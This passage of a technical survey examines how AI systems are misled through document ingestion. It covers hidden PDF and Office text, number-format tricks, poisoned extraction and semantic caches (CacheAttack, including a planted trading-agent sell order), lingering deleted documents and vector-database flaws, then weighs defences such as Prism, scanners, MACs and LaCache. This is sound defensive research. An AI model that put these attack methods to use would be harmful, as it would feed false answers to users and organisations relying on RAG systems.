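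Semantic overrides, which account for three gaps, replace the visible wording during extraction. The PDF standard lets an author attach alternative text to part of a page, originally for accessibility and copying. The page can show "SAFE" while the attached text reads "FRAUD", and software that uses the attached text extracts "FRAUD". The table that converts codes to letters can be misused in the same way, since one wrong entry can turn every R on the page into an A in the extracted text.

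Hidden text is the largest family, with 11 gaps. A sentence may be transparent, lie beyond the edge of the page or sit beneath an opaque shape. The extraction software reads the text commands without rendering the page, so it includes the sentence.

In a reading-order split, which covers three gaps, every word is visible but the file stores them in an unexpected order. Suppose a page has two columns and three rows that a person reads across as A B, C D, E F. If the file stores the left column first, software that follows the stored order returns A C E B D F. In a table of names and amounts, this could attach an amount to the wrong name.

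The remaining eight gaps concern font decoding. The font lacks some of the information that extraction needs. A viewer can still draw the right shapes, but extraction programs have to infer the letters and don't all infer the same ones. In one test file, the page shows ABC, but some programs return CAB because the names of the shapes are misleading. A letter-by-letter comparison of the two texts would find the difference. Liu and Ming write that any check based on comparing the texts would miss it because both contain the same letters, but that is true only of a check that ignores order.

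A filter that removed all hidden text would thus leave 14 of the 25 gaps open. It also couldn't restore visible text that the extraction had lost. To capture both requirements, Liu and Ming define V(D) as the set of claims a person can see in document D, and Xₑ(D) as the set of claims in the text that extractor e produces from it.

- Soundness: Xₑ(D) contains no material claim that is absent from V(D) or contradicts it.
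- Completeness: Xₑ(D) omits no claim in V(D) whose absence would change the outcome of the task.

A claim is material if its presence, absence or contradiction would change the answer to a question or the facts in a summary. An extraction can be good enough for one task and fail another, since a lost footnote may not matter for a summary of a manual but can be the only source of the answer to a question about a safety limit. The definitions concern claims rather than words, so an extraction can pass without the page numbers and can fail if it has all the right words in the wrong order. An extraction is unsound if it includes a material claim from a hidden sentence, and incomplete if it omits one from a footer. If the travel policy shows $60 and the extraction gives $90, it is both unsound and incomplete.

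### Results for PDF software and commercial services

Liu and Ming ran a one-page test file for each gap through 16 PDF programs and extraction pipelines. Every gap affected at least one of them. Adobe Acrobat had the fewest gaps, with nine, and LlamaParse, a tool designed for language models, had ten. PyPDF, a widely used extraction library, had 20, and Pdfium, an open-source PDF engine, had 22. The low counts slightly understate exposure, because a program that failed or returned nothing didn't count as exposed. Acrobat, for example, failed to export text from several of the font-decoding files.

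Liu and Ming next tested seven commercial services in March 2026 through the services' APIs. They made ordinary requests, such as asking for a short summary of a news article. The planted material was always a false claim or a wrong answer, never an instruction. They counted a gap as exposed if the model's output contained the false version at least once in ten attempts.

This criterion is lenient toward the attacker, but that makes little difference here, because 161 of the 169 successful combinations of gap, service and task succeeded in at least eight of their ten attempts. When Liu and Ming removed the gaps from the same documents, none of 1,260 runs produced the false version. They also tested each vendor's web chat by hand.

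| Service | Gaps exposed through the API (of 25) | Gaps exposed in web chat (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen (different models for API and chat) | 17 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 |

Models released since then don't necessarily close the gaps, because the gaps arise mainly in the software that prepares the PDF for the model. Three Anthropic models of very different capability, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, had the same 15 gaps. GPT-5.4 had 21 gaps through OpenAI's API but 17 through Microsoft's Azure. GPT-5.5 had 18. The three gaps that disappeared all relied on text that was off the page or too small to see, while the semantic overrides still worked. Running a model locally didn't help much either, since the desktop applications Ollama and LM Studio passed on the false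 text for 16 and 17 gaps respectively.

Existing filters also caught only some kinds of hidden text. OpenDataLoader, the only publicly available extractor in the test that advertised protection against hidden prompts, removed nearly invisible tiny text and hidden layers but kept white text and text beneath other objects. Kimi's service removed most hidden paragraphs but often missed a few hidden characters at the end of a visible reference code, which is enough to change the answer to a question about the code.

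These tests gave each model the document directly. In a RAG system, the false text, like any other false passage, would also have to survive being split into chunks and then be retrieved. Liu and Ming note this but do not measure how often it happens. But once a wrong extraction is in the store, the system can reuse it for many questions.

### Stored values and displayed values in Office files

Text extracted from Word, Excel and PowerPoint files can differ from the visible document in ways that text from PDFs can't. Each file is a compressed package of linked files that store text, formatting and positions separately, and the standard for them is more than 5,000 pages long. For *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) analysed the source code of common extraction libraries to find where in a file they can read text. Li then put a unique marker in many of those places, ran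 ten widely used extractors and checked which markers appeared in the output.

In 31 of these places, which Li calls channels, the output of at least one extractor differed from what a reader sees in the default view. In 19 channels, extractors included content that the reader would not see, such as hidden rows, speaker notes and text beyond the edge of a slide. In 12, they omitted visible content, such as footers, footnotes and text boxes. PowerPoint extractors mostly added content, while Word extractors mostly omitted it. Two of the Word extractors, python-docx and Unstructured, each omitted six kinds of visible content.

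Even an extractor that finds every cell of a spreadsheet can return a different number from the one on the screen. In Li's example, a cell holds the total of a budget, stored as 1,000,000. The cell has a number format that ends in a comma, which tells Excel to divide the number by a thousand for display:

displayed value = 1,000,000 / 1,000 = 1,000

The cell stores 1,000,000, but its format displays it as $1,000. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors returned the stored value, and only Apache Tika/POI returned $1,000. A manager could approve a budget of $1,000, and an assistant could then report the same cell as a million.

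The stored number is sometimes the correct one. People use this format to show large figures in thousands. Under a heading such as "in thousands of dollars", a reader would understand a displayed $1,000 as one million dollars, which matches the stored value. The attacker's sheet has no such heading. If a sheet does have one, the usual extraction can still mislead, because a model that applies "in thousands" to the stored 1,000,000 would arrive at one billion. Giving the model the displayed number and any heading leads to the right reading in both cases.

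Li built five attacks from these divergences and tested them on eight systems. Four were chat assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot), and four were coding agents, which choose or write their own programs to open a file. Each system received each attack ten times, with an ordinary request that didn't hint at a problem. An attack succeeded if the system gave the false reading without mentioning a discrepancy.

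| Attack | The reader sees | The extraction contains | Success rate across the eight systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden claim | A report with no security certificate | The report with a claim of certification | 65% |
| Omission | A footer with a pressure limit of 80 psi | No pressure limit | 58% |
| Number format | $1,000 | 1,000,000 | 88% |
| Slide order | "Contractor indemnifies Client" | "Client indemnifies Contractor" | 50% |
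| Split word | "authorized" | "unauthorized" | 61% |

The slide attack works because PowerPoint stores the position of each text box but no reading order. Some extractors follow the order in the file. Others sort the boxes by vertical position, so a box that is even imperceptibly higher comes first. The split-word attack puts a hidden "un" directly before the visible "authorized", and the extractor joins them into "unauthorized".

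The attacks succeeded in 64% of 400 trials, and every system failed all ten trials of at least one attack. Gemini failed all 50 of its trials and ChatGPT failed 20 of 50. The false reading appeared in 80% of trials with Claude's chat assistant but in 24% with Claude Code, a coding agent from the same company. Li takes this as evidence that the way a file reaches the model matters more than the model. The comparison is imperfect because the chat assistants had to summarise the file, while the agents received a task for each document, such as finding the total due on an invoice. The agents' records are better evidence. They show that Claude Code and Google's Antigravity, which resisted most attacks, unpacked the files and inspected their parts, whereas GitHub Copilot CLI and Codex, which failed more than 80% of their trials, relied on the text from a standard extraction. The test also used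 only a few documents per attack, so a system that repeated an error ten times with one document might not make it with most documents.

In a more controlled experiment, Li gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 only extracted text and asked a neutral question about it. With text from markitdown, Microsoft's extraction tool, all three models gave the false reading in every trial of the four attacks tested. With text from a clean version of the same document, they answered correctly every time. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the inflated total against the individual items and found that they matched, because the extraction had ignored the number format for those as well. A model can't recover the $1,000 figure from text that contains no trace of the format.

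The choice of model can still matter if the model controls how the file is read. Li also tested Notion, a document application that offers several models. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered from the extracted text and failed every trial. Grok-4.6 first obtained the same kind of text but also used a vision model to examine the rendered document, and it resisted all five attacks.

### Rendering the page and comparing the two texts

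Grok's success in Notion suggests that systems could avoid the problem by turning each page into an image and reading it with a vision model or optical character recognition (OCR), software that recognises letters in images. Text that isn't visible can't enter this way, and the letter tables inside the PDF no longer affect the result.

Rendering and OCR are slow and expensive. On Liu and Ming's computer, they took more than 20 seconds for an average academic paper. Li estimates that text extraction is roughly a hundred times cheaper than rendering a document for a vision model, and the difference grows with the number of pages.

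This may explain the behaviour of Gemini's web chat. It exposed none of the 25 gaps in one-page files, which suggests that it read the rendered page. Liu and Ming then put harmless pages in front of the page with the attack. Gemini still exposed no gaps when the file had 40 or 80 pages in total, but at 120 pages it exposed 21, including all the overrides and all the hidden text. That was more than its API had exposed on the short files. The service apparently switched to text extraction for longer documents, although Liu and Ming could only infer this from its answers. It did not tell the user about any change, so a test with a short file would have wrongly suggested that longer files were safe too.

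Processing time matters less in RAG than in a chat service, because a RAG system usually reads each file only once. Twenty seconds per document may be acceptable for a few thousand policies, but not for millions of web pages.

Rendering a file can also give the system different content from what the employee sees, because two programs can display the same Office file differently. In Li's study, one of the two rendering programs misread the number format of the budget total, so a system that relied on it alone would have replaced one wrong figure with another.

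A more cautious design compares the rendered text with the extracted text and sends differences to a person. It could catch both added and missing content, whatever the technical cause. Liu and Ming recommend this as a long-term direction but did not build it. Deciding which differences are harmless is difficult because OCR makes mistakes, and alternative text for blind readers is supposed to differ from what is on the page. Too strict a comparison would flag a large share of ordinary documents, while one that ignored small differences could miss a changed digit.

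### Scanning the file structure

Liu and Ming built a static scanner that inspects a PDF's structure, without displaying the file, for features that can make the extracted text differ from the visible document. These include replacement text, unpainted letters and incomplete fonts. A scan takes less than 0.3 seconds per academic paper.

The scanner's rules recognised all 25 test files, but Liu and Ming had written each rule for the specific gap being tested, so this result shows only that the rules work as intended. The scanner flagged five of seven samples from someone else's attack toolkit. The other two used metadata and zero-width characters, which it wasn't designed to detect.

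| Feature found | 5,000 PDFs from the web | 4,722 academic papers |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | 0.46% | 0.02% |
| Hidden text | 0.48% | 0.11% |
| Ambiguous reading order | 1.53% | 3.08% |
| Incomplete font information | 0.24% | 6.81% |

These are the shares of ordinary files that the scanner flagged. The high figure for fonts in academic papers comes largely from LaTeX, a typesetting system that many researchers use, which often produces fonts without a table of letters. Liu and Ming examined 30 of the flagged papers and found no attacks. An operator who blocked every flagged file would lose a noticeable part of a scientific collection. It is better to use the scanner, as Liu and Ming suggest, to choose which files get the slower comparison with the rendered page, although it would still miss any attack it has no rule for.

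### Prism's reconstruction of the reader's view

For Office files, Li proposes a defence called Prism, which works out from the file what a reader would see and gives the model that text. Most of the necessary rules are in the standard, including which rows are hidden and how a number format changes a value. Prism applies them in a fixed sequence to a file f:

C(f) = serialize(order(display(visible(atoms(f)))))

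Starting from the inside, "atoms" collects every piece of text, "visible" removes the pieces that the default view hides, and "display" converts stored values into displayed ones. Then "order" arranges the pieces and "serialize" joins them into continuous text. For the budget, Prism finds the stored 1,000,000, checks that the cell is visible, applies the format and passes on the displayed value. For the manual, it includes the footer with the pressure limit because the main text refers to it.

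This takes about half a millisecond per document on average, compared with 63 milliseconds for markitdown. The standard doesn't determine everything, however. For example, the position of a floating text box can depend on how a program breaks lines. In such cases, Prism renders the document with two programs, LibreOffice and Apple Quick Look, and a vision model reads both images. If the results agree, Prism uses them, and if they don't, it marks the passage as ambiguous. Rendering takes about 12 seconds. In Li's sample of real files, 99% of presentations, about 21% of Word documents and about 4% of spreadsheets contained a text box or drawing text that might need rendering.

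Prism corrected all five attacks and 28 further attack documents, which Li generated by varying the wording, values and hiding places. Three models answered wrongly all 84 times when they read an ordinary extraction of those documents, and never when they read Prism's text. For slides, the rendering step found the right order in all 14 layouts that had only one sensible order. These are good results, but the same person designed the attacks and the defence, and the 28 documents used the same mechanisms as the original five.

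The part of Prism that works without rendering doesn't yet cover chart text or print headers in Excel, or the content of PowerPoint files. It also failed to detect text half a point high in a separate test, and Li has not yet tested whether the vision model would handle such text correctly.

Prism can also leave the existing extractor in place and only report differences. To avoid flagging ordinary slides, this mode allows whole lines to appear in a different order, so it can miss the slide attack if each text box is a separate line.

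In checking mode, Prism flagged five of 193 harmless documents (2.6%). Li counts these as false alarms, although several contained a real divergence, such as text outside the visible slide. The rate in an ordinary office could well be higher. The 193 documents came from a collection for testing software, and Prism flagged none of the collection's 56 spreadsheets. But in Li's sample of real files, 7% of spreadsheets displayed a value that differed materially from the stored one, and 7% of Word documents contained hidden text. If the extractor ignores the formatting behind these differences, Prism ought to flag these files too, and someone would have to review them.

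Some organisations may also want the model to read more than the default view shows. Speaker notes appeared in 71% of the presentations in Li's sample, and they may explain a slide that contains only a chart. Prism's definition of the reader's view excludes them. An operator who wants to keep the notes could store them separately and label them, so that an answer based on them doesn't appear to come from the slide.

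## Cached extractions that no longer match their source

The system has to keep a copy of the text it extracts because extraction is slow. At the 20 seconds per paper that Liu and Ming measured for rendering and OCR, 10,000 papers would take more than two days. An operator who wants shorter passages or a new embedding model needs the same text again and can reuse the copy. LlamaIndex lets operators keep the ingestion pipeline's cache in a remote database such as Redis or MongoDB.

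A wrong entry in an extraction cache can affect every question about the document. If the cached text of the travel policy gives a dinner limit of $90 but the PDF shows $60, every employee who asks about the limit gets the wrong answer. Rebuilding the vector database from the cache doesn't fix the error.

An entry can be wrong for four reasons, which need different remedies:

- Misreading: the extractor got the text wrong, perhaps because of hidden text or a misleading font, and the cache saved the result as correct.
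- Edit: somebody changed the saved text in the store.
- Stale entry: the owner changed or deleted the file, but the old text stayed.
- Mistaken match: the text is correct but belongs to a different file, because both files have the same cache key.

Editing a cached extraction requires write access to the store. An outsider may be able to cause a misreading by supplying a deceptive file, a stale entry by deleting a false document after the system has indexed it, or a mistaken match by preparing a file whose key matches another's. All three also happen by accident.

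### Building a cache key

The simplest cache key is the file name. Each addition to it prevents a further failure.

| Cache key | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| File name | Confusion between files with different names | Two departments each have a "policy.pdf", or a new version keeps the old name |
| Name and hash of the file's bytes | Mistaken matches, and old text for a changed file | The operator installs a better extractor, but the cache still returns the old one's text |
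| Name, hash and extractor version | Reuse of an old extractor's misreadings | The operator turns on a filter for hidden text, but old entries still contain it |
| Name, hash, version and settings | Reuse of text produced with other settings | Edits, deleted files and misreadings by the current extractor |

Once the cache key includes the hash, it doesn't need the file name, which only makes the system process identical copies more than once. The version should cover everything that affects the extracted text, including the OCR model and any fonts the software uses to render the page. This may be impossible with a commercial extraction service, which could update its model without changing the version number that customers see.

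A hash can also omit part of the content. vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, identified images it had already processed by hashing their raw pixel values, without the width, height or colour mode. Six pixels that alternate between black and white form vertical stripes in an image two pixels wide and a checkerboard in one three pixels wide, but both images have the same hash. OSV's *GHSA-c65p-x677-fgj6* (2025), an advisory in a public database of software flaws, gives the example of a 30×100 image and a 100×30 image with the same pixel sequence. vLLM could then use the cached result for the wrong image, and an attacker could construct such a pair. The advisory recommends also hashing the dimensions, colour mode, format and colour table. The colour table matters because the same pixel numbers can stand for different colours.

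This flaw, CVE-2025-46722, affected versions from 0.7.0 until the fix in 0.9.0. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46722* describes it as a way to poison the cache. Its severity score was a moderate 4.2 out of 10, partly because an attack is difficult. MITRE's *CVE-2025-46722* includes a US government assessment from May 2025 that lists no exploitation. A cache of OCR results that hashed scanned pages in the same way would presumably have the same problem, although this flaw was not in an extraction cache.

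LlamaIndex's ingestion cache stores the results of steps that come after extraction, such as splitting the text into passages and embedding them. As of August 2026, its code computes each cache key as a SHA-256 hash of the step's settings and the text and metadata that enter the step. The key doesn't include a hash of the original file, but this does little harm because when the system rereads a changed file, the new text produces a new key. The key also has no explicit software version, so if an update corrects an error in a step without changing its settings, the cache can continue to return the old result.

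LlamaIndex's key has a gap similar to vLLM's. The code joins the texts of all the passages in a run without marking where each one ends, so two lists of passages that join into the same string get the same key, even if they are split in different places. The practical risk is probably small, because metadata between the passages makes such a match unlikely and the words would be the same anyway. Including each passage's length in the hash would remove the risk.

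LangChain, another popular toolkit for building RAG systems, has an *index* function that hashes each passage with its metadata and skips any passage whose hash is already on record. As of October 2026, the function uses SHA-1 by default. LangChain's documentation warns that a motivated attacker could construct two texts with the same SHA-1 hash, and recommends other hash functions for new applications.

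For example, an attacker could submit a false text and later replace it with an innocent one that has the same hash. The software would skip the replacement as a duplicate, so the false text would stay in the index while a reviewer saw the innocent one. The attacker has to construct both texts, so this doesn't work against a document that someone else has already written. Existing users who change the hash function will get duplicates unless they also change the index.

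### Changed and deleted documents

Even a complete key doesn't help after the owner deletes a file. The system no longer looks up that file's extraction, but passages made from it can remain in the vector database, where a search by meaning can still find them.

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with Copilot for Microsoft 365. An employee puts a false sales report in a shared folder, waits for Copilot to index it and then deletes it. For a short time, Copilot still answers from the report and cites it with a link to a page that no longer exists. The manager who asked the question can't check the source or find out who wrote it. The paper's sample answer combines the genuine revenue figures with the false report's percentage declines, so it may be an illustration rather than an exact transcript.

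The researchers measured how long Copilot kept using deleted content by repeating the same question until the answer changed. Copilot used a false document for about 42 seconds after it was deleted. When they removed the false text but kept the document, Copilot used the text for another 74 seconds. In a similar test of whether confidential content remained available, the times were 164 and 183 seconds.

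An attacker would need good timing to use a period of three minutes or less. But a false answer can outlast that period if somebody saves it in a new document, which Copilot can then index as a source. The period might also be longer in a large company. When the researchers added false documents instead of deleting them, Copilot's answers took 74 seconds to change with 100 genuine documents and one false one, and 406 seconds with 500 genuine and 50 false ones. They didn't report a comparable series for deletions. They had no access to Copilot's internal workings, so they inferred the cause from its behaviour. Microsoft may have changed the service since 2024.

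RoyChowdhury and colleagues attribute the delay to Copilot updating its index only periodically. They consider periodic updates acceptable for public documents or non-binding advice.

In systems built with LlamaIndex or LangChain, the passages of a deleted document can stay indefinitely, because neither toolkit removes them by default.

| Setting | Old version of a changed document | Deleted document |
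|---|---|---|
| LlamaIndex, "upserts" (default) | Removed | Kept |
| LlamaIndex, "duplicates_only" | Kept | Kept |
| LlamaIndex, "upserts_and_delete" | Removed | Removed |
| LangChain, no cleanup (default) | Kept | Kept |
| LangChain, "incremental" or "scoped_full" | Removed | Kept |
| LangChain, "full" | Removed | Removed |

The LlamaIndex rows apply when the pipeline has both a document store and a vector database and a document keeps the same identifier. If renaming a file changes its identifier, "upserts" treats it as a new document and leaves the old version in place. The "upserts_and_delete" setting removes documents from the document store and vector database but does not clear the ingestion cache, which needs a separate command.

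LangChain keeps its list of hashes, sources and writing times in a separate record. According to LangChain's guide, a search can return both the old and new versions of a changed document during indexing. The "incremental" setting shortens this period by deleting old versions continuously. The guide also warns that the record doesn't include entries added to the database by other means. A passage an intruder writes directly into the database could therefore survive even a "full" cleanup.

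Complete deletion also carries a risk. LangChain's "full" setting deletes anything missing from a run, so the operator must supply the entire collection every time. Glean's *Indexing modes* describes the same trade-off in a commercial search product. Full runs remove deleted documents from the index, but they use a lot of resources and are never safe to run on part of a collection. Incremental runs use few resources but leave deleted documents in the index. If a network failure made a folder look empty, a full run could remove all its documents. An operator could reduce this risk by requiring approval before a run deletes an unusually large number of documents.

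### Edited entries

An attacker can edit a cached extraction without changing its key, because the system computes the key from the file, the extractor and the settings. Checking the key therefore won't detect the edit. LlamaIndex's code, for example, looks up the key and uses any entry it finds without further checks.

The saved text therefore needs its own hash. An ordinary hash isn't enough, because an attacker who can edit the text can replace the hash too. An authenticated hash, usually called a message authentication code (MAC), also depends on a secret, so an attacker without the secret can't compute a valid one for the edited text. A suitable value would be

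tag = MAC(secret; cache key, extraction, expiry date)

Including the cache key in the calculation prevents an attacker from reusing a valid text and its tag from another document's entry. The expiry date limits how long an attacker can use an old copy of an entry, for example to bring back a misreading that the operator has since corrected. The calculation takes well under a millisecond for a typical document, so the main difficulty is protecting the secret.

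This argument is based on how MACs work, since none of the studies above tested them in a RAG system. A valid tag doesn't show that the extraction was right, because the extraction service tags incorrect extractions too. Every program that checks tags needs the secret and could use it to forge them, a weakness that digital signatures avoid.

Tags on the extractions also don't protect the passages in the vector database, which an intruder can edit directly. Two flaws in Milvus, an open-source vector database, gave outsiders that access. The first, CVE-2025-64513, let an attacker bypass all authentication and gain full administrative control, including over reading, changing and deleting data. OSV's *GHSA-mhjq-8c7m-3f7p* (2025) rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and lists fixes in versions 2.4.24, 2.5.21 and 2.6.5. Until they can upgrade, operators can remove one header field from every request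 before it reaches Milvus, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-64513*.

The second, CVE-2026-26190, became public three months later, in February 2026. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-26190* (2026), Milvus by default opened a monitoring port that also accepted commands to change data and manage credentials, without requiring a password. OSV's *GHSA-7ppg-37fh-vcr6* (2026) rates this flaw at 9.8. Strong passwords would not have protected an operator if an attacker could reach the port, so it's safer to block outside network access to the database as well. The system should also check a separate tag on each passage at retrieval.

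Neither flaw is evidence that anyone has poisoned an extraction cache. Patil edited stored passages, and RoyChowdhury and colleagues deleted source documents, but neither tested how altering a cached extraction affects answers. Xu and colleagues define knowledge poisoning as inserting malicious content into a document collection, file, graph or memory, and don't list cached extractions as a separate target.

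The danger of an edited extraction is therefore an inference from related systems, but a fairly safe one, because the edited text would reach the model through the same kind of passage that Patil altered. The edit might be even harder to detect, since the system would compute the embeddings from the false text and they would match it.

### Costs of prevention and checking

Restricting write access is probably the easiest control to add. Only the extraction service needs to write to the cache, so the programs that answer questions can have read-only access. The disadvantage is that an answering program can no longer process a document missing from the cache and save the result itself. If several extraction programs share one cache, an intruder who takes over any of them can write false entries for all of them, and can give those entries valid tags if the programs also share the secret.

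Expiry limits how long an outdated extraction can last. If each entry expires after 30 days, the old extraction of an edited document stays in use for at most 30 days after the edit, but only if the system also replaces the passages made from it. For a collection of 10,000 documents, the system has to extract about 333 documents a day, which takes nearly two hours at 20 seconds each. Expiry doesn't correct misreadings, because the same extractor will normally make the same mistake again.

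The operator can also extract a random sample of documents again and compare the results with the cache. Suppose N is the number of entries, m of them are wrong, and the operator checks n each day. If n is small compared with N, the chance of finding at least one wrong entry in a day is approximately

1 − (1 − m/N)ⁿ

Checking 200 random entries a day, at 20 seconds each, would take just over an hour. If 100 entries in a collection of 10,000 are wrong, the chance of finding at least one of them on the first day is about 87%. If a single entry is wrong, the chance of finding it is 2% a day, or about 45% over 30 days. Random checks are therefore good at detecting widespread damage but will often miss an attacker who changes one figure. Going through the collection in order would check every entry within 50 days, although an attacker who knew the schedule could restore the correct text before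 the check. A few important documents, such as the travel policy, are worth checking every day.

Checking a cached extraction with the same extractor that produced it reveals edits and stale entries but repeats any misreading. Checking with a different extractor or against the rendered page can also find misreadings, but it causes more false alarms. A vision model may word the same page differently from one run to the next.

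When a check finds an error in a cached extraction, the operator has to correct the extraction and delete the passages and embeddings made from it. This requires a record of which file each passage and embedding came from. The record also has to cover saved answers, because a semantic cache can return them without searching the corrected documents.

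## Cached answers and saved memories, from 2024

A semantic cache can reuse an answer from one user's conversation for another user. The second user sees an ordinary answer and can't tell who asked the earlier question or what else that question contained. Because the system skips the search and the model when it reuses an answer, the filters and votes that protect against false passages never run. *Similarity Is Not Validity* therefore considers a poisoned cache more serious than a poisoned document collection, where the model at least processes the passages before it answers.

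Assistants with a memory feature also save facts and preferences from one conversation and add them to the model's input in later ones. In both cases, the system trusts the text because it is already in the store, even if an outsider caused it to be there.

### Valid and invalid reuse

For a new question q and a stored question k, the cache's rule for reusing the stored answer is

cos(E(k), E(q)) ≥ τ

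where E(k) and E(q) are the two embeddings and τ is the threshold. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, give the default threshold as 0.8 for GPTCache, the largest open-source semantic cache, and 0.75 for Amazon's service.

Suppose a cache stores the answer "Mont Blanc" for the question "What is the highest mountain in the Alps?", whose embedding is (1, 0). The embeddings in this example are invented.

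| New question | Embedding | Similarity | Reuse of "Mont Blanc" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which Alpine peak is the tallest? | (12, 5) | 12/13 ≈ 0.92 | Valid |
| What is the highest mountain in the Swiss Alps? | (24, 7) | 24/25 = 0.96 | Invalid |

With a threshold of 0.8, the cache returns "Mont Blanc" for both questions. Mont Blanc is on the border between France and Italy, so the answer about Switzerland is wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.94 would make the results worse, because the cache would reject the correct reuse and still allow the incorrect one.

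Such errors happen without an attacker. *Similarity Is Not Validity* replayed three collections of real prompts with a threshold of 0.90 and counted a match as valid if the benchmark classed the two prompts as equivalent. Matches were valid 15.8% of the time for chatbot prompts, 14.2% for search queries and 53.3% for classification tasks.

### Planting an answer

In the attack by Wu, Wang and colleagues, an ordinary user sends a question that resembles one that other people are likely to ask, with added text that gets the model to give the attacker's answer. The attack succeeded 76% to 93% of the time, depending on the service and the wording, on Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba semantic caches that held 1,000 other questions. In a test on GPTCache in which the attacker didn't know the embedding model, about 96% of reworded versions of the target question also received the false answer.

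A poisoned entry may not last long. Caches have limited space, and Alibaba's cache deleted entries after ten seconds by default, so the attacker has to keep planting the answer. If another stored question is closer to the victim's, the cache can also return that question's answer instead. But on a busy service, even an entry that works only occasionally can reach many people.

In January 2026, *From Similarity to Vulnerability* introduced CacheAttack, in which the attacker adds text to a malicious request to bring its embedding close to that of the victim's question, even if the two are on different subjects. The attacker can't edit the cache and doesn't know its embedding model or threshold. An automated search therefore tests possible additions on a public embedding model, and the attacker tries only the promising ones on the real service. Response times show whether an attempt worked,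 because a cached answer arrives sooner than a new one.

The researchers tested 50 questions from Natural Questions. In GPTCache, the poisoned entry matched the victim's question 83% of the time, and the answers to 77% of the questions showed the effect of the injected instruction. The match rate was 78% on Amazon's service and 87% on Microsoft's. A slower version, which tested every candidate on the real service, did up to four percentage points better.

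The harm can be greater when the cache stores an agent's actions. In one demonstration with a trading agent, the attacker planted a cached response that included an order to sell 5,000 shares. When another user later asked about market news, the cache matched the question to that entry, and the agent placed the order in that user's account.

The attack also works, though less reliably, when the attacker's embedding model differs from the one the cache uses. The table gives the match rates for four common models, rounded to whole percentages.

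| Cache's model | Attacker uses MiniLM | Attacker uses GTE | Attacker uses E5 | Attacker uses BGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 93% | 80% | 56% | 51% |
| GTE | 79% | 92% | 60% | 56% |
| E5 | 54% | 58% | 94% | 87% |
| BGE | 50% | 53% | 82% | 93% |

Attacks transfer well between MiniLM and GTE, and between E5 and BGE. Even with the least suitable practice model, attacks succeeded about half the time, so keeping the embedding model secret gives limited protection. Adding a secret string to every question before embedding it makes the attacker's practice model less accurate, but this lowered the match rate by at most 21 percentage points.

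### Matching paraphrases and resisting collisions

*From Similarity to Vulnerability* argues that this weakness is inherent in semantic caching, because similar questions must have similar keys. The more loosely a cache matches paraphrases, the more likely false matches, or collisions, become.

The paper supports the argument with a lower bound. Let v be the share of new questions for which a stored answer would be right, and h the share for which the cache returns it. Then

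share of matches that are wrong ≥ 1 − v/h

If a cached answer is right for a share v of all questions and the cache returns it for a share h, correct matches can't exceed v, so at least (h − v)/h of the matches are wrong. For example, if the answer is right for 5% of questions and the cache returns it for 8%, at least 37.5% of the matches are wrong. If the cache returns it for only 4%, the bound is negative and rules nothing out. A cache that matches too often must therefore make mistakes, but the formula doesn't prove that every cache that recognises paraphrases is open to attack.

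The trade-off does seem to apply to designs that compare only embeddings. An embedding can't contain more information about whether an answer fits than the text it came from, and usually contains less. *Similarity Is Not Validity* tested this by training classifiers to detect poisoned matches. With about 5% of valid matches wrongly rejected, a classifier that used only the embeddings of the two questions caught 61.5% of the poisoned matches in the hardest class. One that used three measures derived from the wording of the stored question and answer caught 96.7%.

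A cache also needs less collision resistance than a cryptographic hash, because it only has to separate questions that need different answers, not every pair of different texts. A cache that could do this perfectly would accept every paraphrase and reject every attack, so the trade-off need not hold for every cache.

For example, a model could convert each question into a standard form, such as a subject, a place and a date, and the cache could reuse an answer only when these forms match exactly. If the system then answered the standard form instead of the user's wording, the attacker's additions would no longer affect the stored answer. The attacker could still try to manipulate the conversion. None of these studies tested such a design.

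### Checking the start of the answer

*LaCache* (August 2026) checks the answer as well as the question. When a new question matches a stored one, the model writes the first 20 tokens of a new answer, and the system compares their embedding with that of the stored answer's first 20 tokens. If the two are similar enough, the user gets the stored answer. Otherwise, the model completes the new one. The attacker can word the question freely but has less control over the answer, which must differ from the true one to do harm.

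The researchers tested CacheAttack and a version of Wu, Wang and colleagues' attack with two language models and two embedding models. The check reduced the share of malicious answers that matched the victim's question from 79–95% to 0–4%. An attack that surrounded the question with false background information still matched 14% of the time with the check in place. The check also rejected some valid matches, lowering the share of harmless paraphrases that received a stored answer from 95–100% to 85–93%.

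Writing 20 tokens for every match takes time, but less than writing a whole answer. A query took about 69 milliseconds when a small model drafted the tokens. The researchers estimate that the system keeps 73% to 97% of the computing savings of an ordinary semantic cache. A RAG system would probably keep less. Its model needs the retrieved passages to begin a correct answer, so the system would have to run its search every time, even when a query matched the cache.

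The paper proves that the check detects attacks with high probability under two assumptions. The false answer must have a clearly different embedding from the true one, and the difference must appear in the opening tokens. An attacker can violate the second assumption by requesting the correct answer first and the malicious content afterwards. This succeeded in 17% of attempts, although the malicious content often contradicted the correct answer before it.

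A small factual change can also defeat the check. "The meal limit is $60" and "The meal limit is $90" probably have almost the same embedding, as Patil's measurements of altered figures suggest, so the check would likely accept the false answer. The paper acknowledges that its guarantee does not cover subtle misinformation, but argues that such attacks are harder to carry out and of limited use to an attacker. That argument is unconvincing for prices, doses or company rules, where a single figure can be the whole answer.

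### Checking the text of the stored question

*Similarity Is Not Validity* (September 2026) proposes a defence that looks for the attacker's additions in the stored question. A poisoned question has to resemble the victim's question, but it also needs something extra to make the model give a false answer. Removing the extra text should make the rest more similar to the victim's question. The defence measures this as the Deletion Gain:

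DG(k, q) = max cos(E(s), E(q)) − cos(E(k), E(q))

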